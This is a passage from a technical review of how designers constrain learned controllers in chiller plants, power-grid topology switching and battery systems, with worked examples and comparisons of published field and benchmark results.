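Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values the facility manager chose. The formula sets a sliding limit on $t_1$. Suppose $t_1$ is the chilled-water temperature and $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, with the invented values $l_1=48$, $h_1=42$, $l_2=60$, $h_2=80$ and $h_3=50$, all in °F. When it is 60°F outdoors, the part after the 3 equals 48. Adding 3 gives 51, and the outer minimum cuts this to 50, so the water may be no warmer than 50°F. At 70°F outdoors the limit is 45 + 3 = 48°F, and from 80°F upwards it is 42 + 3 = 45°F. On this reading, the software needed a formula with seven quantities to express the simple rule that hotter weather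 requires colder water.

Facility managers could easily judge whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list all such situations in advance as inequalities. They worked out the list for BCOOLER with Trane and the developers, and mistakes were common. Some were simple, such as mismatched units between the sensor readings and the constants in the constraints.

### Limits that were too tight

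In some control cycles, BCOOLER produced no command. Its developers found that some of the constraints conflicted, so the filters had removed every candidate command.

Limits that are each reasonable can conflict. In an invented example, each running chiller needs at least 1,500 gallons of condenser water per minute, each pump may deliver at most 1,800, and one of the three pumps must stay off for maintenance. These limits are compatible on most days, but on a hot afternoon the plant needs all three chillers, which require 4,500 gallons per minute, and the two available pumps can deliver only 3,600. Whoever debugs the problem has to decide which limit to relax, since the software has no basis for choosing. Luo and colleagues narrowed the conflicts in their real system down to particular sets of constraints, then resolved them with Trane.

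A limit can also be too tight without leaving the controller stuck. Nothing visibly fails, but the plant saves less energy than it could. The team found such limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional rule-based controller. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed those constraints. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them, which suggests the written limits were stricter than the plant's normal practice.

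This comparison is good at finding limits that are stricter than existing practice, but it cannot find missing limits. If a certain harmful command would never be sent under the conventional rules, nobody may have thought to forbid it, and the records of operation under those rules contain no example of it. Checking a controller this way therefore tends to loosen its constraints.

### Levers kept from the learned model

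The developers considered another lever, the order in which the chillers start and stop, but left it out. The plant could change this order only every few weeks, and the chillers also had to share running time in certain proportions over several weeks. BCOOLER would have had to predict weeks ahead to use this lever well, whereas a change in water flow takes full effect in about five minutes.

The published list of levers includes the number of running chillers, but the learned model did not choose it. To protect the machines, no chiller could turn on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off therefore required predicting whether the others could cool the building for the next two hours, while the other levers needed predictions of only 5 to 15 minutes. The developers wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on engineering knowledge and the plant's records. In mild weather,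 for example, running two chillers used more power than running one at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. The learned model then set the other levers. Fixing the number of mechanical chillers in advance also simplified the search by dividing the seven million combinations by four.

Leaving this choice to rules may have sacrificed little performance. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control* describes another simulated plant, where a learned controller chose the number of chillers and the condenser-water setpoint. It learned essentially the rule that engineers already use, starting the second chiller at a load of about 720 kilowatts and keeping the condenser water about 4°C above the wet-bulb temperature. Learned control may improve more on the rules in other plants, especially if their chillers differ in size and efficiency.

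*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) studies a plant with three large chillers and one small one, serving up to nine buildings at an Australian university. The learned policy controls only the water flow through each chiller, which determines which chillers run. The supply temperature stays at 6°C. A penalty in the reward discourages frequent switching, but no fixed rule forbids it. Over a two-month evaluation, energy use was 66.5 megawatt-hours under the policy and 92.4 under the existing rules, a saving of 28%. The policy ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the existing rules did, but only for short periods when demand was very low. Musgrave and colleagues describe no live control of the plant, so the 28% is a benchmark result.

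### Mechanical and free cooling

In mechanical cooling, a plant cools water by running its chillers' compressors. Some plants can also use free cooling when the weather is cold enough, which cools the water without the compressors. Each mode has its own levers and constraints, and BCOOLER also had to decide when to switch between them.

BCOOLER used a single action space for both modes. It always produced a value for every lever, and the plant ignored the values that did not apply. This was simple to build, but it filled the candidate list with duplicates. If the plant ignores the two free-cooling levers during mechanical cooling, the seven million combinations contain only about 442,000 different commands, each appearing 16 times.

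Savings can differ a lot between modes. ClimaMind sells learned control for cooling plants, and its *Deployment registry* lists a data centre whose operators measured the modes separately. The company reports savings of 17.2% in free cooling and 7.5% with the chillers running. The registry includes no independent confirmation of these figures, but if they are right, the plant's average savings would depend heavily on how much cold weather the test included.

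### Learning what each lever does

BCOOLER also had to learn the effect of each lever from data, and the plant's historical records were a poor source because the conventional rules had kept many settings the same. A model could predict energy use fairly well from those records using only the weather, the load and other sensor readings. Early versions of BCOOLER's model ignored the commands completely, which made them useless for choosing between commands.

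The developers tested for this by changing one lever in a recorded situation, for instance from two chillers to one, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect. Restricting the inputs to the most relevant sensors and commands helped, but the model still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use, although those pumps consume a lot of power. The team eventually trained the model only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, because the levers varied much more in that data than in the historical records, which were roughly ten times as large.

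New data accumulated slowly, at about 300 samples a day. BCOOLER tried a promising but uncertain command about 5% of the time, always chosen from the candidates that had passed its filters. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, developers have to negotiate how much the controller experiments with the people who run the facility, who often want it to start using what it has learned soon. A lever that is rarely safe or welcome to move may therefore stay poorly understood for a long time, even though the controller is allowed to use it.

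### The live tests

BCOOLER and the conventional rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. They sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to more common conditions.

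Suppose BCOOLER uses 10% less energy than the rules in mild conditions and 2% less in hot ones. If three-quarters of the hours are mild, the overall saving is 8%.

The real savings were about 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use complex. In the test that Luo and colleagues show in detail, BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did.

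BCOOLER's test was relatively well designed, because it covered a whole chiller plant for three months and used a measured baseline. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests in buildings and judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. Common weaknesses were comparing the new controller with a simulated baseline, controlling only part of a building, and testing for less than a week. BCOOLER's savings are also plausible compared with the 15% average for the commercial-building tests that avoided those weaknesses.

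With daily alternation, one controller can affect the next one's results. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that a building's walls and floors store heat, sometimes for days. If one controller lets the building get slightly warmer, the next has to remove the extra heat, and discarding two hours may not be enough to separate their effects. Grouping the hours by load helps because the extra heat raises the load, so those hours are compared with other high-load hours. But grouping doesn't attribute the extra cooling to the controller that caused it.

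Before the tests, Trane had tuned the conventional rules that served as the baseline, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. But those rules kept the condenser-water setpoint constant, while the rule in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control* adjusts it to the wet-bulb temperature. BCOOLER saved energy partly by choosing colder condenser water, and a better conventional rule might have achieved some of that saving.

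The savings were also largest in cool weather at low load and smallest in hot weather at high load, when the equipment was close to its maximum and the controller had fewer choices. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the full-year average could differ. BCOOLER's results improved during the test, but Luo and colleagues cannot say whether the cause was more data for the model, fixes to software problems, or autumn weather that left more room for savings. They report the 9% and 13% savings without a margin of error, as do most such studies. Only 9% of the papers Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed gave confidence intervals.

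The largest gap is that the team ran no ablations, which are tests that remove one component of a system to measure its contribution. Equipment, weather and load changed over time, so each ablation would have needed another long side-by-side trial, and the team did not have time. Nobody therefore knows how much of the saving came from the learned model and how much from the hand-written rules for the number of chillers. It's also unclear how much each lever contributed, or whether a controller with six levers would have done nearly as well.

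### What later deployments have published

Field evidence is still scarce, and a 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, concludes that it has not kept pace with the algorithms. The fullest later account of a live system is *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Its system controlled the units that blow cold air into two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024.

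Their controller acts at a lower level than BCOOLER. It directly sets the fan speed and the opening of the cold-water valve on each air-cooling unit, so a room with 11 units has 22 levers. PID loops on each unit would otherwise control these settings.

The data centre's operator let the researchers control 4 of the 11 units at first, then 6, and finally all 11, as results came in. In a series of three-hour tests with one to all 11 units under learned control, efficiency tended to improve as the number rose. This is better evidence on the value of extra levers than the BCOOLER trials could provide, although adding more units of the same type is different from adding a new type of lever.

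Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14–21% and no safety violations. They measure the electricity used by the air-cooling units divided by the electricity used by the servers, which leaves out the chillers that make the cold water. The learned policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, and the researchers acknowledge that a wider valve can marginally increase energy use on the water side. The chillers may therefore use more energy, offsetting some of the saving. The reported savings are not comparable with BCOOLER's 9% and 13%, which are for a whole plant. The highest savings, 20–21%, come from tests of one to two days in October and November, with a baseline from two days in May. The researchers ran ablations on a small test facility with 22 servers and one cooling unit, but these tested parts of the learning method rather than the levers.

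The two systems act at different levels, but that does not settle the earlier question about setpoints and direct control. Khabbazi and colleagues found that 71% of field tests in commercial buildings used setpoints or other supervisory commands, but their comparison of the savings from the two approaches was inconclusive.

Vendors publish less detail, but sometimes include limits that academic papers leave out. In ClimaMind's *Cooling plant case*, the controller adjusts only the speeds of the condenser-water pumps and the cooling-tower fans. The pumps may run between 42 and 50 hertz and the fans between 22 and 50 hertz. The pumps' lower limit keeps the flow from dropping too far. The plant's interface also has places for the chilled-water temperature and the speed of the chilled-water pumps, but the company has reserved these for later, and its *Pharmaceutical cooling plant* confirms that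 the measured result does not include them. At another plant, described in a separate *Cooling plant case*, the towers ran at a fixed speed, and the controller adjusted two pump speeds and the temperature of the water leaving the chiller. The test there alternated between learned and conventional control from 24 July to 18 August.

The speed ranges of the pumps and fans limit how much power the controller can save. If power rises with the cube of speed, a pump at 42 hertz still uses about 59% of the power it uses at 50 hertz, while a fan at 22 hertz uses only about 9%. The controller can therefore cut the pumps' power by at most about 41% from full speed, unless it can switch pumps off.

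## Switching actions on the transmission grid

The designer of a controller for a transmission grid limits it by choosing which arrangements of the switches it may select. Most of the controls in a cooling plant are quantities, which a designer can limit by narrowing their range, but switches have no range to narrow.

### Why operators switch

Every transmission line has a thermal limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and disconnecting it is often better than letting it be permanently damaged. But its power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn. The operator cannot simply send less power down a busy line, because physics determines how power divides among the available paths.

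*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two ways to relieve an overloaded line. Redispatch costs money because producers have to adjust their output. Topology actions cost almost nothing, but operators underuse them because the options are hard to search.

Suppose a substation has two generators, producing 80 and 40 megawatts, and two lines, North and East, that lead to the same city. East has twice the impedance of North, so with everything on one busbar, North carries 80 megawatts and East carries 40. North's limit is 70 and East's is 100, so only North is overloaded. Disconnecting North would put all 120 megawatts on East, a larger overload. But the operator can put the small generator and North on one busbar, and the large generator and East on another. Each line then carries only the output of its own generator, 40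 megawatts on North and 80 on East, and both are within their limits. The drawback is that a fault on East would now cut off the large generator.

*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) models a substation with a link between its two busbars. The substation acts as a single node when the link is closed and splits into two when it is open. On real equipment, a split takes a series of switching operations. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues follow the usual practice of leaving out these operations and let the learned controller choose only the final arrangement.

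### Counting the arrangements

If a substation has $n$ elements (line ends, generators and loads) and two busbars, there are $2^n$ ways to assign the elements. The busbars are interchangeable, so moving every element to the opposite busbar produces the same electrical circuit. Each arrangement therefore appears twice, and the number of distinct ones is

$$\frac{2^n}{2} = 2^{\,n-1}$$

Six elements give 32 arrangements. Two such substations give 32 × 32 = 1,024 joint choices, and three give 32,768.

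Some arrangements are invalid because they leave a busbar with generators or loads but no line, which cuts those elements off from the grid. If $m$ of the elements are not lines, $2^m-1$ arrangements do this. A substation with four lines, one generator and one load has three such arrangements, so 29 of the 32 remain.

Designers often go further. Subramanian and colleagues require every busbar in use to have at least two elements, including a line. This removes the four arrangements in which one line is alone on a busbar. A stricter rule requires two lines on every busbar in use, so that the loss of one line cannot cut off the elements there. This rule would have excluded the split in the example above. If the substation is split, two of its four lines must go on each busbar. *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies* (2026) shows in an appendix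 that there are three distinct ways to do this. The generator and the load can each go on either busbar, which makes 12 arrangements, or 13 including the unsplit substation.

| Rule, added to those above it | Arrangements left |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Count mirror images once | 32 |
| No generator or load without a line | 29 |
| At least two elements, one of them a line, on each busbar in use | 25 |
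| At least two lines on each busbar in use | 13 |

These rules check one substation at a time, so two arrangements that are each valid can together split the grid into disconnected parts, called islands. Subramanian and colleagues used a test grid with 14 substations. It has 112 permitted arrangements when each substation is counted separately, but more than 23 million combinations.

The number of arrangements depends much more on the size of the largest substations than on how many substations there are. A single substation with 17 elements has 65,536 distinct arrangements. Van der Sar and colleagues count 178 valid busbar actions on one version of the 14-substation grid, 66,810 on a grid with 36 substations, and 72,957 on one with 118.

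### The competitions and their simulator

In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The first used a 14-substation grid and allowed only topology actions. In 2020, the organizers moved to larger grids and added planned maintenance and an opponent that disconnects lines. In 2021, entrants could also raise an alarm when they needed a human operator, and they scored points for raising it early enough before a failure. The 2022 round, repeated in 2023, added batteries and much more wind and solar power.

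RTE also publishes Grid2Op, the simulator used in every round since 2020 and in most of the research. In it, a controller can move elements between busbars, switch lines, change or curtail generation, and charge or discharge batteries where the grid has them. The simulator handles voltage and the balance of supply and demand. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), Grid2Op records each element's busbar as 1 or 2, or as −1 if the element is disconnected. An action can specify the arrangement a substation should have. If the substation already has that arrangement, the action does nothing, which *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) calls an implicit do-nothing action.

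Time advances in five-minute steps. By default, a controller may rearrange one substation and switch one line per step. On the largest grid, it may change up to three of each, with at most one in each of three areas. After changing a substation or line, the controller cannot change it again until a cooldown ends, which took 15 minutes in the study by Subramanian and colleagues.

The key measurement is line loading, the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit:

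$$\rho_e = \frac{\text{flow on line } e}{\text{thermal limit of line } e}$$

In the same study, a line loaded above 150% trips immediately. If a line is loaded between 100% and 150%, the controller has ten minutes to fix the problem before the simulator disconnects it. A line disconnected either way stays out for 50 minutes. A run ends early, just as it would in a national blackout, if any generator or load loses its connection, however small it is, if the grid breaks into islands, or if the power-flow calculation finds no solution.

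Researchers usually report how many time steps a controller keeps the grid running. The competitions use a score from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout earns −100, doing nothing earns 0, and completing the scenario safely earns 80. The last 20 points are for reducing energy losses.

### Shortening the list

Designers first remove mirror-image actions, which differ only in swapping the two busbars. One of the two 2019 winners cut its busbar actions from 312 to 156 this way, and Grid2Op now does it automatically. Designers then apply structural rules. On the 14-substation grid, requiring two elements per busbar reduces the list from 178 actions to 133, and requiring two lines reduces it to 73. On the 36-substation grid, the two-line rule still leaves 65,985 actions, almost 99% of the list, because most ways of splitting a large substation leave several lines on each side.

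Larger grids therefore need a method that selects actions by their simulated effects. A program runs through many scenarios, and whenever a line is in danger, it simulates every action one step ahead and records the one that most reduces the highest line loading. The designer keeps all the recorded actions or only the most frequent ones. A 2020 entry used this method to cut the 36-substation list to 208 actions, or 0.3%. Most designs that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed keep between 0.3% and 3% of the busbar actions on the two larger grids.

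Some designers divide the actions among several agents instead. In one arrangement, an upper agent picks the substation and a lower one picks the new configuration. In another, regional agents each propose an action and a coordinator chooses between them. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) assigns one agent to each of the 20 lines of the 14-substation grid, plus a manager that decides which of them acts. Each agent observes only its own line and a summary of the surrounding grid from a shared neural network. Without that network, the system survived an average of 785 steps on ten test scenarios, compared with 647 for doing nothing, so the agents needed information about more than their own lines. Dividing the grid this way gives each agent fewer actions to learn without removing any from the system as a whole.

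The last method lets the controller act only when line loading reaches a chosen level, called the activation threshold. Nearly all the designs in the survey use one, typically around 0.95. Van der Sar and colleagues tested several values with PPO on the 14-substation grid. With a threshold of 0.8 in both training and testing, the agent completed 13% of the four-week scenarios. It completed 47% with 0.9, 79% with 0.95, and even more with 0.99. An agent with a low threshold has to learn when to leave a healthy grid alone, and it makes many unnecessary changes. The 0.99 threshold also gave the longest survival when an opponent was attacking lines.

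Many designs also control line switching with a fixed rule instead of the learned policy. The rule reconnects a disconnected line as soon as possible. BCOOLER's developers similarly left the number of running chillers to rules.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Van der Sar and colleagues tested the survey's own PPO agent against a greedy agent, which learns nothing. Whenever a line is in danger, the greedy agent simulates every action on the list for one step and takes the best. In scenarios without attacks, the greedy agent completed all of them with 133 actions, while PPO completed 79%. PPO's only advantage was speed. It took about 2 milliseconds per decision and the greedy agent took 370, a difference that doesn't matter when decisions are five minutes apart. But at the same speed per action, the greedy agent would need about three minutes to try all 66,810 actions on the 36-substation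 grid, and it would take longer still because larger grids are slower to simulate.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, look further ahead with an agent based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. When a line passes 98% of its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 branching sequences of actions and takes the first action of the sequence that keeps the grid running longest. A neural network learns which branches to try first. The best version, whose only reward was 1 for each step the grid stayed up, survived 98.4% of the steps, compared with 91.8% for an improved PPO agent. However, it needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for PPO. The scores are averages of each run's peak, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. A version with no learned guidance still survived about 90% of the steps, and Zetto and colleagues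 suggest that the search and the hand-written rules may matter more than the learned policy.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, keep the full list and make a new shortlist each time the grid is in danger. First, a mask removes the actions that the rules forbid at that moment. A neural network then predicts the highest line loading that would follow each remaining action, and the program keeps the 64 or 512 actions with the lowest predictions. The learned policy chooses among these, with its scores adjusted by a "Gibbs prior" that favours low risk:

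$$p(a) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{predicted loading after } a}{\tau}\right)$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the preference stronger. With $\tau = 0.1$, an action with a predicted loading of 0.9 gets about seven times the weight of one with 1.1.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, ask whether a much simpler program can replace the neural network. They trained a PPO agent with 219 actions, recorded its actions whenever a line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to the records. The agent used 149 of its actions, but two dominated, one at substation 8 and one at substation 3. The tree reached the three-week limit in 59 of 100 test scenarios, compared with 37 for the agent and 3 for doing nothing. One likely reason the tree did better is that the agent was only partly trained and still chose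 at random among actions it rated similarly, while the tree always takes the same action in the same situation.

*A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) compares agents that all use the same short list of actions, taken from the work of Subramanian and colleagues, but represent the grid differently. The best agent completed 96.7% of the test scenarios. Most actions were again at substations 3, 4 and 8.

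The table converts each result into the average share of the maximum number of steps that the controller survived.

| Study | Substations | Actions available | Baselines | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Sar and colleagues | 14 | 133 of 178 | Doing nothing 20.9%, greedy 100% | 87.3% |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 | 203 of 405 | Doing nothing 10.5%, PPO 91.8% | 98.4% |
| Degenkolb and colleagues | 14 | Fixed short list | Network without a grid graph 96.3% | 99.3% |
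| Dmitruka and Freivalds | 14 | 219 | Doing nothing 26.2%, PPO 64.2% | 78.2% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14 | 64 of 209 at a time | PPO 83.2% | 100% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 36 | 512 of 66,978 at a time | PPO 69.0% | 88.0% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 | 512 of 73,357 at a time | PPO 5.6%, 2023 winner's method 35.6% | 21.6% |

Scores can be safely compared only within a row, because scenarios last one week in some studies and three or four in others, and a controller that does nothing scores from 10.5% to 26.2% on nominally the same grid. Dogoulis and Cordy tested on only five scenarios per grid. Still, the 14-substation grid is close to solved, while the 118-substation grid, which includes attacks and maintenance, clearly is not.

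### The action missing from the list

The main objection to an offline list is that it may lack the action a rare event requires. A designer who keeps the actions that helped most often in simulation will tend to drop those that help only in unusual conditions. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that the usual method, which evaluates actions only one step ahead, can also discard an action that is useful only in combination with others. Dogoulis and Cordy raise the same concern about conditions that differ from the simulated ones.

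Zetto and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. Their agent learned fastest and most steadily with 203 actions, and less well with 142 or 82. They conclude that heavy pruning removes unusual arrangements that the agent needs in extreme congestion. This is plausible, but they don't identify a scenario where the agent failed because it lacked a particular action. The gap could also come from the training, since van der Sar and colleagues found that their PPO agent's results with a 73-action list changed substantially under different training settings.

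The greedy agent allows a cleaner test because it isn't trained, so poor training can't affect the results. Van der Sar and colleagues ran it with four lists of actions, with and without an opponent attacking the power lines. The nine-action list comes from an earlier study that selected actions for robustness to line failures.

| Actions on the list | Steps survived without attacks | Steps survived with attacks |
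|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 9.6% |
| 133 | 100% | 9.0% |
| 73 | 99.7% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 9.9% |

The shortest list did badly in ordinary conditions but slightly better than the others under attack, whereas the objection implies that it should do worst when lines fail unexpectedly. The PPO agents showed the same pattern under attack, though all their scores were lower. No agent completed a single scenario with attacks, however, so the last column only compares how quickly they failed. These results do not show that nine actions are enough, but they do suggest that missing busbar actions were not the main problem, because having all 178 available did not help. The agents may have needed to plan further ahead or to use other kinds of action, such as redispatch.

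Subramanian and colleagues' agent never succeeded in 35 of its 1,000 one-week scenarios. They trained a new agent on the one with the highest overload, using the same list of actions, and found successful runs. The list therefore contained the actions needed for that scenario, but the first agent had not learned to use them. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe a scenario that ended early for all their agents and say it may need either more actions or longer planning, but nobody has settled which. Searching the full list for an action that prevents the failure in each failed scenario would answer the question, at least for single actions.

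Designers have several ways to reduce the chance that no action on the list will work in a rare event. One is to include outages in the simulations used to build the list. When one team did this on the 36-substation grid, the list grew from 208 to 508 actions and the score rose from 46.9 to 49.1, although the team had also improved other parts of the agent. For the same grid, the winner of both tracks of a 2020 competition used one list of 500 actions normally and another of 232 when certain lines were out. Another group added 30 actions chosen by RTE's experts to a list of 2,000. The 2021 winner tried redispatch if no topology action worked and disconnected lines as a last resort.

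Dogoulis and Cordy make a new shortlist at each dangerous moment, so no action is permanently excluded. However, the network that ranks the actions was also trained on simulations, so it can misjudge an unfamiliar situation and leave out the right action. On the hardest grid, which has 118 substations, the best result came from a list fixed in advance. The 2023 winner's method used such a list and survived 718 steps on average with topology actions alone, while Dogoulis and Cordy's method survived 435. They attribute part of the gap to limiting their method to one action per step, when the rules allow several.

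The objection is therefore right about very short lists, which fail even on ordinary days. For lists of several hundred actions or more that include outages, nobody has shown that missing actions cause many of the failures. A designer who shortens the list should still keep another means of control or a human operator in reserve, because a benchmark includes only the rare events that somebody thought to simulate.

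### From the benchmark to the control room

All these results come from simulation, and none of the studies describes an agent switching equipment on a live grid. Real transmission networks have thousands of nodes, and people in control centres run them around the clock. Subramanian and colleagues, who included staff from RTE and the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, considered autonomous control undesirable and, for the foreseeable future, not dependable enough. They designed their agent to suggest actions that an operator could check first. The 2026 studies are still cautious. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe their tree as a candidate for decision support and say real deployment would need hard filters on its actions, checks against equipment failures, and a conservative fallback. The tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one scenario that it completed.

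Subramanian and colleagues report success in 965 of 1,000 scenarios, but they ran each scenario at least 14 times and counted it as a success if any run survived. That standard is reasonable for an advisory tool whose suggestions an operator can test and reject, but not for an autonomous controller, which gets only one attempt.

The simulator is also less strict than a control room. Operators normally follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any single component. Grid2Op does not enforce this standard, although its opponent makes some failures likely. Subramanian and colleagues also leave out voltage performance and the rapid electrical changes that follow a switching operation. In the benchmark, survival was best when the activation threshold was set at 99% of a line's limit. On a real grid, the failure of a neighbouring line could overload a line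 that close to its limit immediately, so an operator following N-1 would often have to act much earlier.

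## Batteries and other devices whose limits change with their state

A battery's power is continuous, so a designer can limit it to a range, as in a cooling plant. But the range changes after every command, because each command changes how much energy the battery holds.

### The power available at each step

Consider a battery that stores up to 100 kWh and can charge or discharge at up to 50 kW. It now holds 15 kWh, and the owner wants it never to fall below 10 kWh. The controller sends a command every 15 minutes. The battery can spare 5 kWh, and 95% of what it releases reaches the building. Spread over a quarter of an hour, that is

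$$\frac{5 \times 0.95}{0.25} = 19 \text{ kW}$$

The controller can therefore discharge the battery at no more than 19 kW, although the battery is rated for 50 kW. If the software left out the losses and allowed 20 kW, discharging at that rate would leave the battery at 9.74 kWh at the end of the step, slightly below its minimum.

The general rule follows from the energy balance that Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, use for home batteries:

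$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \Delta t\left(\eta_c\,p_{\text{ch}} - \frac{p_{\text{dis}}}{\eta_d}\right)$$

Here $E_t$ is the stored energy, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step in hours, $p_{\text{ch}}$ and $p_{\text{dis}}$ are the charging and discharging power, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_d$ are the efficiencies in each direction. The energy must stay between $E_{\min}$ and $E_{\max}$. Solving for the power, and adding the ratings $\bar P$ and the limits at the grid connection, gives

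$$p_{\text{dis}}^{\max} = \min\!\left(\bar P_{\text{dis}},\; \frac{\eta_d\,(E_t-E_{\min})}{\Delta t},\; X + L - V\right)$$

$$p_{\text{ch}}^{\max} = \min\!\left(\bar P_{\text{ch}},\; \frac{E_{\max}-E_t}{\eta_c\,\Delta t},\; M - L + V\right)$$

where $L$ is the site's own demand, $V$ is its solar output, and $X$ and $M$ are the most it may export to the grid and import from it. Leaving the connection aside and assuming 95% efficiency in both directions, the example battery has these limits:

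| Energy stored | Maximum discharge | Maximum charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kWh | 0 kW | 50 kW |
| 15 kWh | 19 kW | 50 kW |
| 25 kWh | 50 kW | 50 kW |
| 95 kWh | 50 kW | 21 kW |
| 100 kWh | 50 kW | 0 kW |

The power limit depends on the length of the step as well as the stored energy. If a command lasted only five minutes, the spare 5 kWh could supply 57 kW, so the 50 kW rating would become the limit. If it lasted an hour, the limit would be 4.75 kW.

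The connection limit is harder to stay within than the energy limit. Suppose the building uses 12 kW, has no solar panels and may export 5 kW. The battery can then deliver up to 17 kW. If it delivers 17 kW and demand falls to 4 kW halfway through the step, the site exports 13 kW and exceeds its limit, even though the command was acceptable when the controller sent it. The connection limit is therefore an observation constraint, while software can check the energy limit in advance if its estimate of the stored energy is right.

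Temperature and age also change the range. Cold lithium-ion cells accept less charging current, and charging them at high current below freezing can damage them permanently. Vemula and Gajula's dispatch model uses constant power ratings, so a controller that learns from such a model will overestimate how much power a battery in a freezing garage can take. The model does account for ageing by giving a battery at 85% of its original health 85% of its original capacity and a correspondingly lower upper energy limit.

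### What the optimizer does not control

Designers normally keep three things away from a learned controller: the protection of the cells, the protection of the inverter, and the emergency reserve.

A circuit inside the battery pack monitors the voltage and temperature of the cells and disconnects the cells if either leaves its safe range. The inverter has its own protection, which limits current and stops it from feeding a grid that has lost power, where line workers may be making repairs. Both have to react far faster than a controller that acts every 15 minutes. The controller may also receive only the pack's total charge, which can look normal while one weak cell is nearly empty.

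The reserve is different because software could manage it well at 15-minute intervals, but discharging it earns money. Vemula and Gajula counted 107 days in Texas between 2021 and 2025 when the wholesale price reached $1,000 per megawatt-hour in at least one zone, and 28 days when at least 250,000 customers had no power. Only four days met both conditions, all during Winter Storm Uri. A controller that maximizes revenue would lose little revenue by keeping the reserve on most days, but would have the strongest incentive to discharge it during the storm.

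Companies set the backup reserve with simple rules. According to Vemula and Gajula, the Texas supplier Base Power says it keeps batteries at least 20% charged, while Tesla's Storm Watch charges them towards full when a qualifying weather alert arrives. Vemula and Gajula simulated 100 Houston homes in 2024 to test whether a PPO policy could choose the reserve instead. The policy set the fleet's total power and a multiplier on each home's estimated backup need. A fixed 20% reserve covered the first five hours of 75% of the simulated outages. Across ten training runs, the learned policy's share ranged from 31% to 96%. Three runs covered a smaller share than the fixed reserve, and all ten earned less money than it did.

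In a replay of Winter Storm Uri, the best of the ten covered 70% of outages, compared with 91% for the fixed reserve. An override that forced charging to 90% during weather alerts raised its coverage to 98%. But a nearly empty battery can need four hours to reach 90%, and only 8 of 41 large county outages came with four hours of continuous warning. The homes and interruptions were simulated, and another learning method might do better, but the results still give an owner good reason to fix a minimum reserve by rule and let the policy trade only the energy above it.

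### Power commands and operating modes

A controller can command a battery's power directly, or it can choose among operating modes that the manufacturer has built and tested. The most common mode for a home battery is self-consumption, in which the battery charges from surplus solar power and discharges to meet the household's demand. In this mode the inverter follows demand continuously, whereas under a fixed power command the grid covers any change in demand until the next command.

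*How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) combines the two approaches. Ruddick's method, TreeC, learns a small decision tree by testing candidates in a simulator. The tree outputs a number between 0 and 1. Any value below 0.1 selects self-consumption, and higher values set the battery's power. Three of the four trees in the trial ended up charging the battery when electricity is very cheap and otherwise using self-consumption, a rule a homeowner could follow.

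Many water heaters accept only a few standard commands, such as "shed", which postpones heating, and "load up", which heats extra water now. The heater's own thermostat still determines when the water is hot enough. *Reinforcement learning based smart water heater control*, an earlier deployment on real equipment, used these commands and cut electricity costs by 11–14% under a time-of-use tariff. Control through these commands is less precise, since the same command can change power by different amounts in different makers' heaters.

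Finer prediction can still be useful for a water heater. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (2025) reports a field test of a 120-volt heat-pump water heater in one occupied house. The heater had no resistance elements to provide extra heat, and its controller forecast large draws of hot water and heated the tank beforehand. Compared with a 240-volt heat-pump heater with standard controls, average savings were 23% under time-of-use prices and 28% under hourly prices.

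### Devices that must finish a job

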